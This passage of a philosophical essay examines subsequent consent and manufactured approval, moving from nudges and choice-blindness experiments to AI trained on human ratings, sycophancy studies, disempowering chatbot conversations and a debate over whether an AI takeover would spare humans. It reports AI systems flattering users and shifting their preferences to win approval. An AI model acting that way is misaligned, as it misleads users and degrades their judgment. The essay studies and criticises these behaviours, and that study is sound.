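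Howard therefore advises predicting the person's attitude to every option, including doing nothing. An intervention has a good case if the person would reasonably be glad of it and would reasonably regret its absence. Often, though, this comparison doesn't decide between the options. A deaf child might be reasonably glad to have received a cochlear implant as a baby, and equally glad to have grown up without one. Harman thinks parents should choose the implant because deafness closes off more than it offers. Howard, like many deaf people, doubts this. They have to argue about it on other grounds, because the child's future approval could support either choice.

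### When a nudge shapes the judge

Governments and employers face a milder version of the problem when they use nudges, such as reminders and default settings, that steer people without removing options. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein proposed that nudges should make people better off "as judged by themselves". In *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, Sunstein (2017) shows that this test is easy to apply if people already know what they want. In one of his examples, Luke has heart disease and wants to take his medicines but forgets, so he welcomes his doctor's text reminders.

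The test of subsequent consent is harder to apply to someone like Sunstein's Mary. We can suppose that her employer automatically enrols her in a cheap health plan with limited cover, and that she likes it and doesn't switch. If the employer had enrolled her in an expensive plan with better cover, she would have liked and kept that one. Thomas, who is seriously ill, follows his doctor's advice about an operation, but would have followed the opposite advice just as contentedly if the doctor had stressed different risks. Whoever nudges Mary and Thomas can truthfully report that they approve, whichever option the nudge favours.

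Sunstein accepts that we can't use people's approval to decide which nudge to use. He suggests examining directly how well off people are under each option, or finding out what informed people select when they have to choose for themselves. He adds that the criterion still excludes some nudges. When an employer puts salads at the front of the cafeteria, Gretchen starts eating them and likes them, but the nudge would have failed if she had disliked them. She could have disliked them because moving a bowl has little effect on anyone's taste. A more powerful intervention could produce the approval itself, and the criterion would then exclude nothing. Sunstein recalls the end of Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, where the hero loves Big Brother after being tortured.

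Paul and Sunstein (2025) reach a similar conclusion about life-changing experiences in *As Judged by Themselves*. People may be happy whichever way they choose, so their own judgments don't identify one right answer. Measures of welfare might identify one, although there are serious doubts about whether we can compare such different lives.

One could ask people before the nudge as well as after it. Pettigrew (2022), in *Nudging for changing selves*, tests this idea with an example of two people deciding whether to adopt a child. Pettigrew uses illustrative numbers for how much each of them values life with an adopted child and life without one.

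| Person and time | Life without a child | Life as a parent |
|---|---|---|
| Happy Parent, before deciding | 12 | 8 |
| Happy Parent, after adopting | 4 | 128 |
| Unhappy Parent, before deciding | 120 | 128 |
| Unhappy Parent, after adopting | 8 | 12 |

If the government nudges Happy Parent into adopting, he will be delighted, but only because the nudge led to a change in his values. Requiring his approval beforehand as well would rule out the nudge, since at that point he prefers not to adopt. Unhappy Parent prefers adoption at both times, so a nudge would pass this test, even though it would take him from a life he values at 120 to one he values at 12. His case is also a problem for Howard's advice, because he would be glad to have adopted and would regret not adopting, but would be much better off not adopting and feeling slight regret.

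Pettigrew's solution is to weigh the values of a person's present and future selves together. If the present self gets three-quarters of the weight, Happy Parent values parenthood at ¾ × 8 + ¼ × 128 = 38, which is more than 12. Unhappy Parent values it at ¾ × 128 + ¼ × 12 = 99, which is less than 120. So the government may nudge Happy Parent but not Unhappy Parent.

That is a sensible way to protect Unhappy Parent, but it reverses the judgment about Happy Parent that Pettigrew started from. It also seems to reward the wrong thing, because the more powerfully an intervention changes someone's values in its own favour, the more easily it passes. Happy Parent will love being a parent so much that his future self needs only slightly more than a thirtieth of the weight for adoption to win. If some intervention made him value parenthood at 1,000 instead of 128, less than half of one per cent would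 be enough. Pettigrew allows people to ignore a future self whose values are morally abhorrent, and to give little weight to one they don't recognise themselves in. But a brainwasher could choose decent values, and his victim would be safe only if he gave them very little weight.

### Values that would change anyway

Some defenders of hard paternalism think a predictable change of values, or "evaluative shift", can be a reason to interfere. Imagine a woman who cares only about enjoying her youth. She saves nothing and neglects her health, and she accepts that old age will be miserable. By 70, she will probably think her whole outlook was a mistake, but it will be too late to do anything about it.

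On this view, the usual objections to paternalism are much weaker. It is normally arrogant to claim to know someone's values better than she does, but she has no special insight into the values she will hold in 40 years, and people who have watched others grow old may predict them better. Letting her live as she likes now would keep her from doing so later. Someone who makes her save needn't think she is irrational, because he is only siding with one of her own judgments over another. It may also be much cheaper to make her save than to rescue her when she is old. Her values may not change, but defenders of the argument think a serious risk that they will can justify intervening if the hardship would be bad enough. They don't think such a risk justifies stopping someone from getting a tattoo.

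Compulsory saving differs from the nudge to adopt because the woman will probably come to care about her old age whether or not anyone makes her save. If she later approves of the savings scheme, she is judging it by values she would have held anyway, whereas Happy Parent judges adoption by values that adoption produced. It therefore seems useful to ask whether a person would have come to hold her later values without the intervention.

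Even so, the fact that a change would come anyway doesn't show that we should defer to it. Parfit's young nobleman expects to lose his socialist ideals by middle age. The argument from evaluative shift might seem to justify his friends in stopping him from giving away his land, since he will thank them at 50. One difference is that the old woman would be destitute, whereas he would only be less rich. But if that is why we may interfere with her and not with him, the justification comes more from how badly off she would be than from her later approval.

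### Defending choices one never made

Research on "choice blindness" suggests that asking people to explain their approval is a poor way to tell whether the intervention manufactured it. They may give good reasons even when the approval is not their own.

In a Swedish experiment that Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues published in 2005, 120 people looked at 15 pairs of photographs of women and picked the face they found more attractive. The experimenter then handed them the photograph they had picked and sometimes asked them to explain their choice. Three times, he used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected instead. People noticed no more than 26% of these swaps. When they didn't notice, many gave reasons for a choice they had never made, and some mentioned features that only the rejected photograph had, such as earrings.

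The same effect occurs with moral opinions. In 2012, Hall, Johansson and Thomas Strandberg gave 160 people a questionnaire that secretly reversed the wording of two statements after they had answered, so that their answers expressed the opposite view. When the participants discussed their answers, 69% accepted at least one of the reversed statements, and many argued coherently for the opposite of what they had just said.

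Explaining an opinion may help to create it. In a 2018 study, Strandberg and colleagues secretly altered some of the answers that 140 people gave about political issues, and people corrected only about half of the alterations. When they rated the same issues again a week later, their views had moved towards the altered answers. The change was considerably larger among those asked to give arguments. A doctor who asks a patient to explain why her treatment was a good idea might therefore be strengthening the approval he is trying to check.

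The experiments show that someone can give fluent and sincere reasons that played no part in producing her view, so fluent reasons alone can't show that her approval came from her own values. The experiments don't show that people's reasons are usually invented, and it would presumably be much harder to change someone's religion this way than an opinion she formed a minute ago.

### How much approval can tell a helper

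Approval can be good, though imperfect, evidence that help fitted a person's earlier values. Suppose, for illustration, that a helper puts the chance of a fit at 50%, and that 90% of people approve afterwards if the help fitted, but only 20% if it didn't. Out of 200 people, 90 of the 100 whose help fitted would approve, as would 20 of the other 100. Since 90 of these 110 approvals come from people whose help fitted, a person's approval raises the chance that the help fitted her values from 50% to about 82%.

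Now suppose that the intervention also changes people so that 95% approve whether or not the help fitted. Exactly half of the 190 approvals then come from people whose help fitted, so an approval leaves the helper's estimate at 50%, where it started.

| Approve if the help fits | Approve if it does not fit | Chance that it fits, given approval | Chance that it fits, given disapproval |
|---|---|---|---|
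| 90% | 20% | 82% | 11% |
| 95% | 60% | 61% | 11% |
| 95% | 95% | 50% | 50% |

The overall approval rate has risen from 55% to 95%, so the helper will probably feel much more confident, even though approval is no longer evidence that he gave the right help. He has also lost complaints as his best warning, because a complaint in the top row is strong evidence that he got someone wrong, while the few people who complain in the bottom row are no more likely than anyone else to have received the wrong help.

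In practice, he sees only the overall rate, and a rate of 95% could also mean that nearly all of his help fits. To tell the difference, he needs independent knowledge of some people's earlier values. A psychiatrist could compare patients whose advance directives requested a treatment with patients whose directives refused it but who received it anyway, perhaps because nobody found the document in time. If both groups approved equally often, she should suspect either that approval of this treatment means very little or that the directives didn't express what the patients cared about.

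### Tests for manufactured approval

Such comparisons concern groups, but a helper usually wants to know whether one person's approval is genuine. He might ask whether her earlier self, fully informed about the change in her values, would have accepted it. This test gives the right answer about the mad scientist, but it seems to fail in other cases. For example, a young woman in a cult might think that losing her faith is the worst thing that could happen to anybody. Over a year of conversations, a friend persuades her that the leader is a fraud. Her earlier self would never have accepted this change, however well she understood what it would be like, yet nothing seems wrong with her later approval.

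The earlier self can also be too accommodating. A man might ask for a pill that will make him content with a wife who mistreats him, knowing exactly what it does. His request may give the doctor permission, but his contentment afterwards is no evidence that the marriage suits him.

Chwang's requirement that approval come through the person's own reasoning gives the right answers about the cult member and the pill, but it doesn't protect people from someone who controls their evidence. Harman imagines an expedition on which she would find misleading evidence, conclude that she had made an important discovery, and so think the trip worth the expense. If somebody had planted that evidence to win her approval, he would have produced her approval without interfering with her reasoning. The requirement is also too strict about medicine, because it would discount a patient's approval of a drug that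 ended her manic episode without working through her reasoning.

The philosopher John Christman offers a different test. Roughly, a value is a person's own if she wouldn't reject it after reflecting on how she came to have it, as long as nothing has distorted her reflection. Later approval then passes if she wouldn't reject the process that produced it once she learned about that process. The explorer would be furious about the planted evidence, so her approval fails. The old clown's approval seems to pass, because he knew exactly what his father had done and blessed him for it. Christman could reply that something has distorted the clown's reflection, but then we need another way to recognise distortion, which is what we wanted the test for.

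People can also reject the process without discrediting the result. A violinist might learn that her mother made her practise only to impress the neighbours. She could be disgusted by this and still be glad that she plays, for reasons that have nothing to do with the neighbours.

Finally, the helper could ask whether the person would have withheld her approval from a worse intervention. This test, which is the idea behind the numerical example, needs no theory of where genuine values come from. Sunstein's Mary fails it because she would have been content with either plan, even if one was much worse for her. But a man raised in a strict sect might approve of his harsh childhood and say that he would have condemned a lenient one. He passes the test, even though he is judging by standards that his upbringing gave him. To rule him out, we would have to specify that "worse" means worse by values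 he held independently of that upbringing, and he may never have had any.

### Whether education and recovery pass

A test that ruled out all schooling and all psychiatric treatment would be useless, so it matters how each of these four applies to ordinary cases.

| Test | Education | Recovery from mental illness |
|---|---|---|
| Her informed earlier self would accept the change | Most adult students pass; no answer for small children | Usually passes if we ask the person she was before the illness, but perhaps not if we ask her while ill |
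| The change ran through her reasoning | Argument and evidence pass; early habits and tastes fail | Much talking therapy passes; drugs fail |
| She would not reject the process on learning of it | Usually passes, but so does thorough indoctrination | Passes if she accepts how the staff treated her |
| She would have disapproved of something worse | Passes if she can find fault with parts of it | Passes if she still objects to some of what the staff did |

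The requirement that every step go through the person's reasoning works badly here, but a small change would improve it. We can ask whether the intervention left her better or worse able to reason, including about the intervention itself. A drug that ends a manic episode then passes, while one that makes people docile fails. Teaching a small child to share also passes, provided he can question the habit when he is older. A psychiatrist can check for this partly by looking at how a patient handles decisions unrelated to her treatment, rather than at whether she agrees with the psychiatrist. We would still have to check separately that nobody had planted the evidence she reasons from.

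Her remaining complaints are useful evidence too. Some of the American psychiatric patients decided that they had needed hospital but still resented how they got there. Their resentment makes that judgment more credible than uniform praise would have been, though it doesn't prove that they were right.

Upbringing remains the hardest case because small children have so few earlier values to compare with their later ones. Parents can still learn something from adults whose values they didn't shape. Howard suggests that hearing parents of a deaf baby listen to people who have lived with the condition, and these parents could include both adults who received implants as children and adults who didn't. Parents can also make sure their child will be able to disagree with them, for instance by letting him get to know people who live differently and by not making their affection depend on his agreement.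 Billy's approval of the vegetables counts for more if he also feels free to tell his father that the bedtimes were unreasonable.

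## AI systems trained on people's approval

Developers of AI systems use people's approval to shape what a system will do next, whereas psychiatrists and parents mostly use later approval to judge something they have already done. In one common method, people compare answers from a language model and say which they prefer. A second model, called a preference model, learns to predict their choices, and developers then train the first model to give answers that the preference model scores highly. Many chatbots also let users rate a conversation with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Recommender systems, which choose what someone sees next on a video or news site, usually learn from clicks and other signs of engagement.

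A system can raise its ratings by giving people more of what they already want, or by changing people so that they approve more readily of what they get. The second can happen without anyone intending it, and without the system having anything like a plan to manipulate people, because training strengthens whatever behaviour tends to earn a high score.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who makes a small self-binding directive: she asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. If the developers trained the assistant to maximise her future satisfaction, it may do better by soothing her worries about her health than by constantly encouraging her to eat well. She then eats fast food without guilt and is truly satisfied, but she might have been horrified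 by this outcome when she made the request.

### Preferences that the system can change

Engineers often describe a system's task as a Markov decision process. At each step the world is in some state *s*, the system takes an action *a*, the world moves to a new state *s*′ with a certain probability, and a reward function *R* scores the step. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the best policy has the highest expected total reward. Because the reward function stays the same throughout, this description can't represent a person who changes her mind.

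Carroll and colleagues add a variable, *θ*, for the person's cognitive state, which includes her preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects how she evaluates a step. Each *θ* has its own reward function, *R*<sub>θ</sub>. A transition function, *T*(*s*′, *θ*′ | *s*, *θ*, *a*), gives the probability that an action *a* will take the world from *s* to *s*′ and the person from *θ* to *θ*′. The system can therefore change how she evaluates the world as well as the world itself. A policy counts as influencing her if her cognitive states are likely to evolve differently from how they would have if the system had done nothing.

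In the main example, a system can either show Bob conspiracy theories, which turns him into a conspiracy theorist, or do nothing, which leaves him as he was or lets him return to normal if he has already changed. The ordinary Bob gives a step 10 if the system does nothing and −100 if it shows him conspiracy theories. The conspiracy theorist gives −100 for doing nothing and 100 for showing him the theories. The total over three steps therefore depends on which Bob does the scoring.

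| Who scores the three steps | The system does nothing | The system always shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he was at the start | 30 | −300 |
| Bob as he is at each step | 30 | 100 |
| Bob as he is at the end | 30 | 300 |

Carroll and colleagues call a situation like this normatively ambiguous, because no policy is best according to every self the person could become. Developers must choose which self's scores to use, and they may do so without noticing. A recommender system that learns from clicks uses roughly the middle row, because each click comes from the person as they are at the time. Training on people's comparisons of answers they have already read is closer to the bottom row. Developers who learn someone's preferences once and then train a system to satisfy them over a long period are using something like the top row. These matches are approximate, but they suggest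 that two common ways of training reward a system for changing Bob.

By the scores Bob gives at each step, the system loses 100 on the first step and gains 100 on every later one. Its total over *n* steps is 100*n* − 200, compared with 10*n* for doing nothing, so influencing him gives a higher total if there are three or more steps. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for a simple class of cases in which the system can change a person once, irreversibly. If the changed person would give higher average scores in the long run than the unchanged person ever could, then over a long enough period every best policy changes her.

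Making systems plan only one step ahead removes some incentives to influence people but creates others. A recommender system that plans only for the next click has an incentive to offer clickbait, which gets a good response now but leaves users disillusioned later. A system that planned further ahead would take that disillusionment into account.

### Eight ways to choose whose scores count

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that a developer might use once she accepts that preferences change.

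| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each step | Favours turning people into ones who are easier to please |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | Ignores what she thought before the change |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Can lock in her first values, and can still change her |
| Natural shifts reward | That of the selves she would have become without the system | Can't count improvements on that course, and can still permit unwanted influence |
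| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each step, with a ban on altering how she would have developed | Often leaves the system doing almost nothing |
| Myopic reward | The person's now, ignoring all later steps | Permits clickbait and makes the system less capable |
| Privileged reward | That of one self the developer considers correct | Somebody has to choose that self |
| ParetoUD | That of every self she could become, each of whom must find the result at least as good as inaction | Often allows only inaction |

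Their main result is that each of the eight either risks influencing people in ways they wouldn't want or is too cautious to be very useful. They show this with small invented examples such as Bob's, and they assume that the system is given every self's reward function and how its actions would change the person. Real systems would have to learn all of this, so they would face the same tradeoff with worse information.

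Several of the objectives resemble the consent tests. Initial reward relies on what the person wanted earlier, as prior consent does, and final reward relies on what she thinks afterwards, as subsequent consent does. Privileged reward can work like hypothetical consent, for instance when the developer uses the preferences she would have if she knew more and thought faster. The resemblance isn't exact, since a high score is not permission, but the objectives fail in ways similar to the tests.

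Initial reward looks safest because a system gains nothing by winning over a later self whose opinion doesn't count. But if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the developers learn his preferences, the system's best policy is to keep him one, and to pull him back if he begins to lose interest. Retraining the system on his later preferences may not help, because he may still report the old ones. Satisfying someone's initial preferences can also require changing the person. In an example adapted from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, and an AI assistant could motivate him to become one. He then hates living as a poet, but by his original standards the assistant should keep encouraging him. His position is much like that of Pettigrew's Unhappy Parent.

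The natural shifts objective is more promising. It judges the system by the values a person would have come to hold anyway, and the same standard made compulsory saving easier to defend than the nudge to adopt a child. Its drawback is that some people want help to become different from what they would otherwise have been, and may use a tutor or a therapy chatbot for that reason.

ParetoUD allows a system to change someone only if every self she could become finds the result at least as good as being left alone. Among the policies that pass, it picks one where no alternative would be better for one self without being worse for another. This would protect Bob, but it lets any self a person could become veto a policy, including selves that only a bad influence could produce. Carroll and colleagues suggest that if no policy passes, the system's developers should ask whether to build it at all.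 That seems right for some recommender systems but too strict for a tutor, whose pupils often dislike the idea of the work before they start.

### The same ratings for an education and a compulsion

Suppose a man would rate his life at 6 if an AI system left him alone. Instead, the system influences him over several years. His earlier self would rate the resulting life at 2, but his later self rates it at 10.

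| Whose rating the objective uses | Left alone | After the influence | What the objective favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier self | 6 | 2 | Leaving him alone |
| Later self | 6 | 10 | Influencing him |
| Both, with equal weight | 6 | 6 | Neither |

Influence scores higher if and only if the later self gets more than half the weight, assuming that a point means the same to both selves, which is doubtful. A system that served the man well without changing his values might raise his rating to 7, which is worse than the 10 by the later self's ratings.

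The influence could have been a demanding education. The man used to enjoy easy evenings with his friends, and the thought of spending them on mathematics appalled him. The system drew him in, and he now finds the subject so absorbing that he can't imagine going back. Or the system could have induced a compulsion to play a game. He has given up the same evenings, his earlier self would have been just as appalled, and he is just as sure that he wouldn't go back. The ratings are 6, 2 and 10 in both stories, so any rule that uses only those ratings must give the same verdict on both.

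Carroll and colleagues make the same point with another example, which uses the same numbers as Bob's. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and doesn't want her AI personal trainer to nudge her into exercising. Once she has exercised, she feels energetic and wants such nudges, even for times when she will be tired and won't want them. Many people would side with Diana as she is after exercising and with Bob as he is before he sees any conspiracy theories, although the system has influenced Diana by that point and hasn't influenced Bob. Others would say that Diana is entitled to be left alone when she is tired.

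Collecting more ratings wouldn't necessarily help. If the developers asked the changed man to rate his old life, he might give it a 3 whether he now loves mathematics or the game. One could object that the model is incomplete and should include whatever makes the two cases different, such as whether he can stop or can still think clearly about what he is doing. Carroll and colleagues accept that more information might settle the matter in principle, but doubt that developers could collect everything relevant in practice. If developers did add such facts, those facts would distinguish the education from the compulsion, but somebody would still have to decide which facts matter. Tests for manufactured approval are attempts to do this.

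The illustration is also an unusually hard case because the man with the compulsion is content. Many people with compulsions wish they could stop, and if he did too, his later ratings would reveal what the system had done.

*Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that if we define alignment only as satisfying expressed preferences, we can't tell a system that respects people's agency from one that shapes what they come to want. It recommends borrowing models from economics, political science and decision theory that represent preferences as layered and changing. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) adds evidence that people's moral preferences shift over time in different ways. Some participants, for example, came to consider fewer factors in their decisions. They might have worked out which factors matter or grown tired of the questions, and a developer would want to respond differently in each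 case. Such shifts also make it harder to measure a system's influence, because people's preferences might have changed without it.

### Flattery that people prefer

The formal model shows what training on approval could reward. Experiments show how people respond to one kind of influence, sycophancy, which is the tendency of AI models to agree with users or flatter them too much.

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first measured how often 11 language models endorsed what users had done or planned to do. On average, the models did so 49% more often than people did. One set of questions came from an online forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The models sided with the poster in 51% of 2,000 cases where the forum had decided that the poster was in the wrong. Developers have since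 replaced GPT-4o and some of the other models tested, so current rates may be quite different.

The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being someone the forum had judged to be in the wrong, and read a reply that either supported or criticised that person. In the third, 800 participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with an AI model for eight rounds. Afterwards, everyone rated from 1 to 7 how far they had been in the right and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologising.

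| Difference between the flattering and critical versions | First imagined conflict study | Second imagined conflict study | Real conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +2.04 | +1.53 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.45 | −1.03 | −0.49 |

People nevertheless preferred the flattering version. They rated its answers about 9 to 15% higher in quality. In the first imagined-conflict study and the live chats, they also trusted it more, and their stated likelihood of using it again was 13% higher. Many called the flattering models objective, fair or honest. In one experiment, the researchers told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had. Those told it came from an AI thought less of it, but it affected their judgment of the conflict just as much.

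The experiments show that the two kinds of reply led people to different judgments, and that people preferred the reply that supported them. It is less clear how much of the difference comes from flattery. There was no neutral version, partly because participants often took neutral replies as support. An earlier version of the paper, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), explains that in the live chats the researchers instructed one model to treat the user's actions as justified and morally acceptable, and the other to treat them as unjustified and morally unacceptable. Since nobody had established who was right in those conflicts, the second model may have talked some participants into apologising for things they hadn't done wrong. The imagined conflicts are better evidence that flattery misleads people, because the forum's verdict gives at least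 a rough independent standard of who was right.

The experiments also don't show whether people liked the flattering model because it had changed their judgment or simply because it was pleasant to hear that they were right. This may not matter much for training, since a system that learns from such ratings will tend to flatter people either way, and flattery will change their judgment as a side effect. Cheng and colleagues think this has probably already happened, but they infer it from how developers train models and didn't test it by training one on their participants' ratings. They measured intentions after a single session, so we don't know how many participants later apologised.

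### Ratings and regret in real conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for harmful influence in 1.5 million ordinary conversations with Claude, the chatbot made by Anthropic, where two of the paper's four authors work. They define a conversation as disempowering to the extent that it makes a person's beliefs less accurate, her value judgments less true to her values, or her actions less in keeping with them. The last two criteria are close to what Enoch calls nonalienation. A person can make the final decision each time, as these users generally did, and still send a message that doesn't express anything she cares about.

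A transcript rarely shows a user's deepest values, so the researchers mainly measured the *potential* for disempowerment. Another language model rated this potential in each conversation from none to severe. For example, the potential for distorting beliefs was severe if Claude confirmed a delusion, and the potential for distorting value judgments was severe if the user systematically left moral judgments to Claude. On a test set, more than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of people's ratings.

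According to Anthropic's summary of the study, about 1 conversation in 1,300 had severe potential for distorting beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for distorting value judgments, and 1 in 6,000 for distorting actions. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for distortion, compared with under 1% of those about software. Users had usually asked for this kind of help, with questions such as "what should I do?", and seldom objected to the answers.

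Not all such requests are harmful. Someone who can't face writing to her landlord may be glad to have Claude write the letter, and the letter may say exactly what she means. Sharma and colleagues accept that deferring to others isn't bad in itself, and that the ratings could reflect a lasting wish to defer. But a single transcript seldom shows whether a user has handed over a chore or a decision she would have wanted to make herself.

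The researchers also looked for cases where this potential had been realized. In 0.048% of the conversations, they found evidence that users had adopted false beliefs and acted on them, and in 0.018%, that users had acted against their own values. Some users in the second group had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted and regretted it, typically with complaints such as "it wasn't me". Most users in the first group, such as those who had come to believe in conspiracies against them, kept their false beliefs and expressed no regret. These figures are probably too low, because someone who regrets a message may never return to the conversation to say so.

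To find out what users thought of such conversations, Sharma and colleagues analysed a separate sample of more than 500,000 that users had chosen to rate.

| What the conversation contained | Share of thumbs up, compared with all rated conversations |
|---|---|
| Moderate or severe potential for distorting beliefs, value judgments or actions | Higher |
| Signs that the user had adopted a false belief | Higher |
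| Signs that the user had made a value judgment or acted against her own values | Lower |

The ratings seem to fall when people discover that they have acted out of character, but not when they have come to believe something false. This fits the formal model fairly well. The regretful users could still judge what they had done by their old values. The users with new false beliefs judged the conversation by those beliefs, so it seemed helpful to them.

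However, the method partly explains the lower ratings. A user's stated regret was one of the main signs that she had acted against her values, and people who say they regret following advice are unlikely to give it a thumbs up. So the lower figure doesn't show that people usually recognise this kind of influence. People who choose to rate a conversation may also differ from those who don't. And nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different answer, so the higher ratings don't prove that they liked the potentially disempowering parts.

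Training won't necessarily produce more of these answers, even if users do prefer them. Sharma and colleagues tested this indirectly with a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering replies, generated 32 answers to each, and had the preference model pick the best from larger and larger groups of answers. Its choices made disempowering answers neither much more nor much less common. This is more reassuring than the thumbs-up ratings, but it also means that the preference model did little to prevent such answers. The prompts were artificial, and the model that classified the answers was sometimes inconsistent.

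In the rated conversations, disempowerment potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Approval-based training could be one cause, but the study can't show this. Users may have become more willing to discuss personal problems, or different people may have started leaving ratings. Anthropic reports that sycophancy has declined from one generation of its models to the next, which is some evidence against the simplest explanation, that each round of training makes the models flatter people more.

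Sharma and colleagues suggest training on longer-term outcomes as well as immediate satisfaction, and having assistants check in with users from time to time. There is some reason to expect satisfaction and long-term outcomes to differ. They cite two randomised trials of sustained AI use, neither of which found a clear long-term benefit to psychological health or well-being, and in one of them people readily followed the AI's personal advice. Asking a user a month later whether she was glad she had sent a message would catch some of the regrets that an immediate rating misses. It would do much less for a user who still believes, a month later, that his colleagues are spying on him, because he would probably rate the conversation highly again.

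## Which test could guide an AI that cares for people

An AI that didn't seek approval would still need a way to tell what counts as helping a person. Suppose a very capable AI cares about people in the sense that it gives their lives some weight when it decides what to do, whether or not it feels anything. It could help them as they wish, or give them what it considers good for them. Paul Christiano and Nate Soares, who both work on AI safety, argued about this in 2023 in the comments on Soares's post *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*.

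### Whether a kind AI would help people as they wish

They began by asking whether an AI that took control of the world would kill everyone. Christiano thought there was about a 50% chance that a takeover would kill billions of people, but he objected to treating everyone's death as almost certain. He argued that even a tiny amount of kindness might save us, and by kindness he meant respecting the preferences of whatever weaker beings exist. He thought humans would spend much more than a millionth of their resources on this. Since humans are the only intelligent minds we have observed, he found it strange to be confident that an AI would spend less than a trillionth.

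Soares replied that humans aren't kind in this sense either. He might pay $5 to give all the world's fish what they want, but he would rather spend it on satisfying them in a way that also led them to learn the meaning of friendship. His concern for the fish is mixed up with his other values, and he expects the same of an AI, whose other values will probably be much stranger than his.

Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky develop this point in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They note that even people who love nature might remove parasites that cause agony if they could. An AI that wanted to preserve humanity might similarly change us into something it liked better.

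Christiano answered that ordinary people don't help others like this. If they try to help some creatures and the creatures really dislike it, they try something else. Respecting people's preferences usually includes respecting their wish to run their own lives. So he thought a helper could avoid doing something people consider as bad as death without working out what they would want if they were much wiser.

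Soares's response matters most for the consent tests. He worried less about help that people dislike than about a series of changes in which they agree to every step but end up somewhere they would have rejected at the start. A helper who stops only when people object would carry out the whole series.

Another commenter suggested that an AI worried about making such mistakes could leave us alone, and thought that someone who cares about another being's preferences can also care about how that being would want to revise them. A third doubted that this kindness would survive if an AI reflected on its values for long enough, because it might come to care about an idealised version of humanity rather than the people who exist.

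Christiano seems right about ordinary decency, but he was mainly arguing that an AI might care enough to let us live. He accepted that it could easily care about us in ways that conflict with our own preferences. Parents and psychiatrists often overrule people because they care about them, and the intern wanted to keep Mr. R. on his ventilator for the same reason. Even a fairly kind AI would therefore need a separate reason to take a refusal seriously.

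Yudkowsky and Soares list several ways an AI could try to give people what they want and still ruin their lives. It could grant every wish until somebody wishes for humanity's destruction. It could govern by the values of the 2020s, however much people came to hate them. Or it could let people change but push them in directions it preferred. They offer these as illustrations rather than predictions, but the three cases resemble what could go wrong if an AI relied only on present, prior or subsequent consent, respectively.

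### Consent tests in proposals and developers' rules

Yudkowsky's best-known proposal, coherent extrapolated volition, is a form of hypothetical consent. As a footnote in the supplement describes it, developers would point an AI at what people are trying to do, or at what they *would* be trying to do if they were wiser, knew more and were more who they wished to be. This replaces a list of every human value and leaves room for people's values to improve. It also uses an internal standard much like Ben-Moshe's ideal self. But Yudkowsky and Soares write that the idea is still at the level of alchemy. They consider it much more important that an AI let people correct it when people notice a mistake.

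Even a perfect version would have the limitation Enoch found in hypothetical consent. It could keep an AI's help in line with people's deep commitments, but it wouldn't let them make the final decision. Soares acknowledged in the exchange with Christiano that most people probably don't yet see why they should prefer their extrapolated wishes to their less considered ones. If so, many would refuse the result, and the AI would need a justification for overruling them.

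A contractualist might instead have an AI follow rules that everyone affected would agree to, much as Rawls based his principles of justice on a hypothetical agreement. Such rules could help an AI settle conflicts between people, such as over who should receive a scarce medicine. They add less when someone refuses help that concerns only herself, because people designing the rules might well agree to let everyone refuse such help, and the AI would then go by her present answer.

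Developers already use some of these ideas in the principles they write for today's models. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes the values and behaviour Anthropic wants from Claude, applies a hypothetical test to users' dependence on Claude. Reliance is acceptable if the person "would endorse [it] on reflection". Someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it, but the situation is different if she has said that she wants to improve her skills. If a user relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can provide it while showing that it cares about her having support elsewhere.

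Askell and colleagues also give weight to present consent. If a user wants a bug fixed in a way Claude disagrees with, Claude can say so but should then try to fix it her way. They want Claude to consider her long-term wellbeing without being paternalistic, and they hope people will feel better off afterwards, which is a modest kind of later approval. They mostly ask Claude to balance these considerations by judgment. That seems workable for code and essays, but it gives less guidance if a capable AI is confident that a person would later endorse what she now refuses.

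OpenAI is more explicit about that conflict. On 29 October 2026, it revised its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values because instructions don't cover every situation. One of the five values in the new version is human agency, which means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

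Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage about a user who might regret sending an angry email. The model can mention the possible regret and help the user think it over. But even if it can predict the user's conclusion, it should not act as though the user had already reached it. OpenAI recognises that a model which aims only at immediate approval will often serve people badly, but warns that one which privately decides what they "really" want risks paternalism.

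This is close to Enoch's point about the salt. But Mowshowitz complains that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers and so don't show what to do in difficult cases. The email example is easy because the user can think again in ten minutes and loses almost nothing by waiting. These documents also set out what developers intend, and a model may behave differently, as Askell and colleagues admit about Claude.

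### A woman who refuses to stop feeling lonely

Imagine that Ruth is 74 and very lonely. Her husband has died and most of her friends have moved away. The AI that manages her medical care could use a safe, painless treatment to permanently remove her capacity to feel lonely. She would still enjoy company but would never miss it. Ruth understands all this and says no, because she wants someone to visit her and doesn't want to stop missing people.

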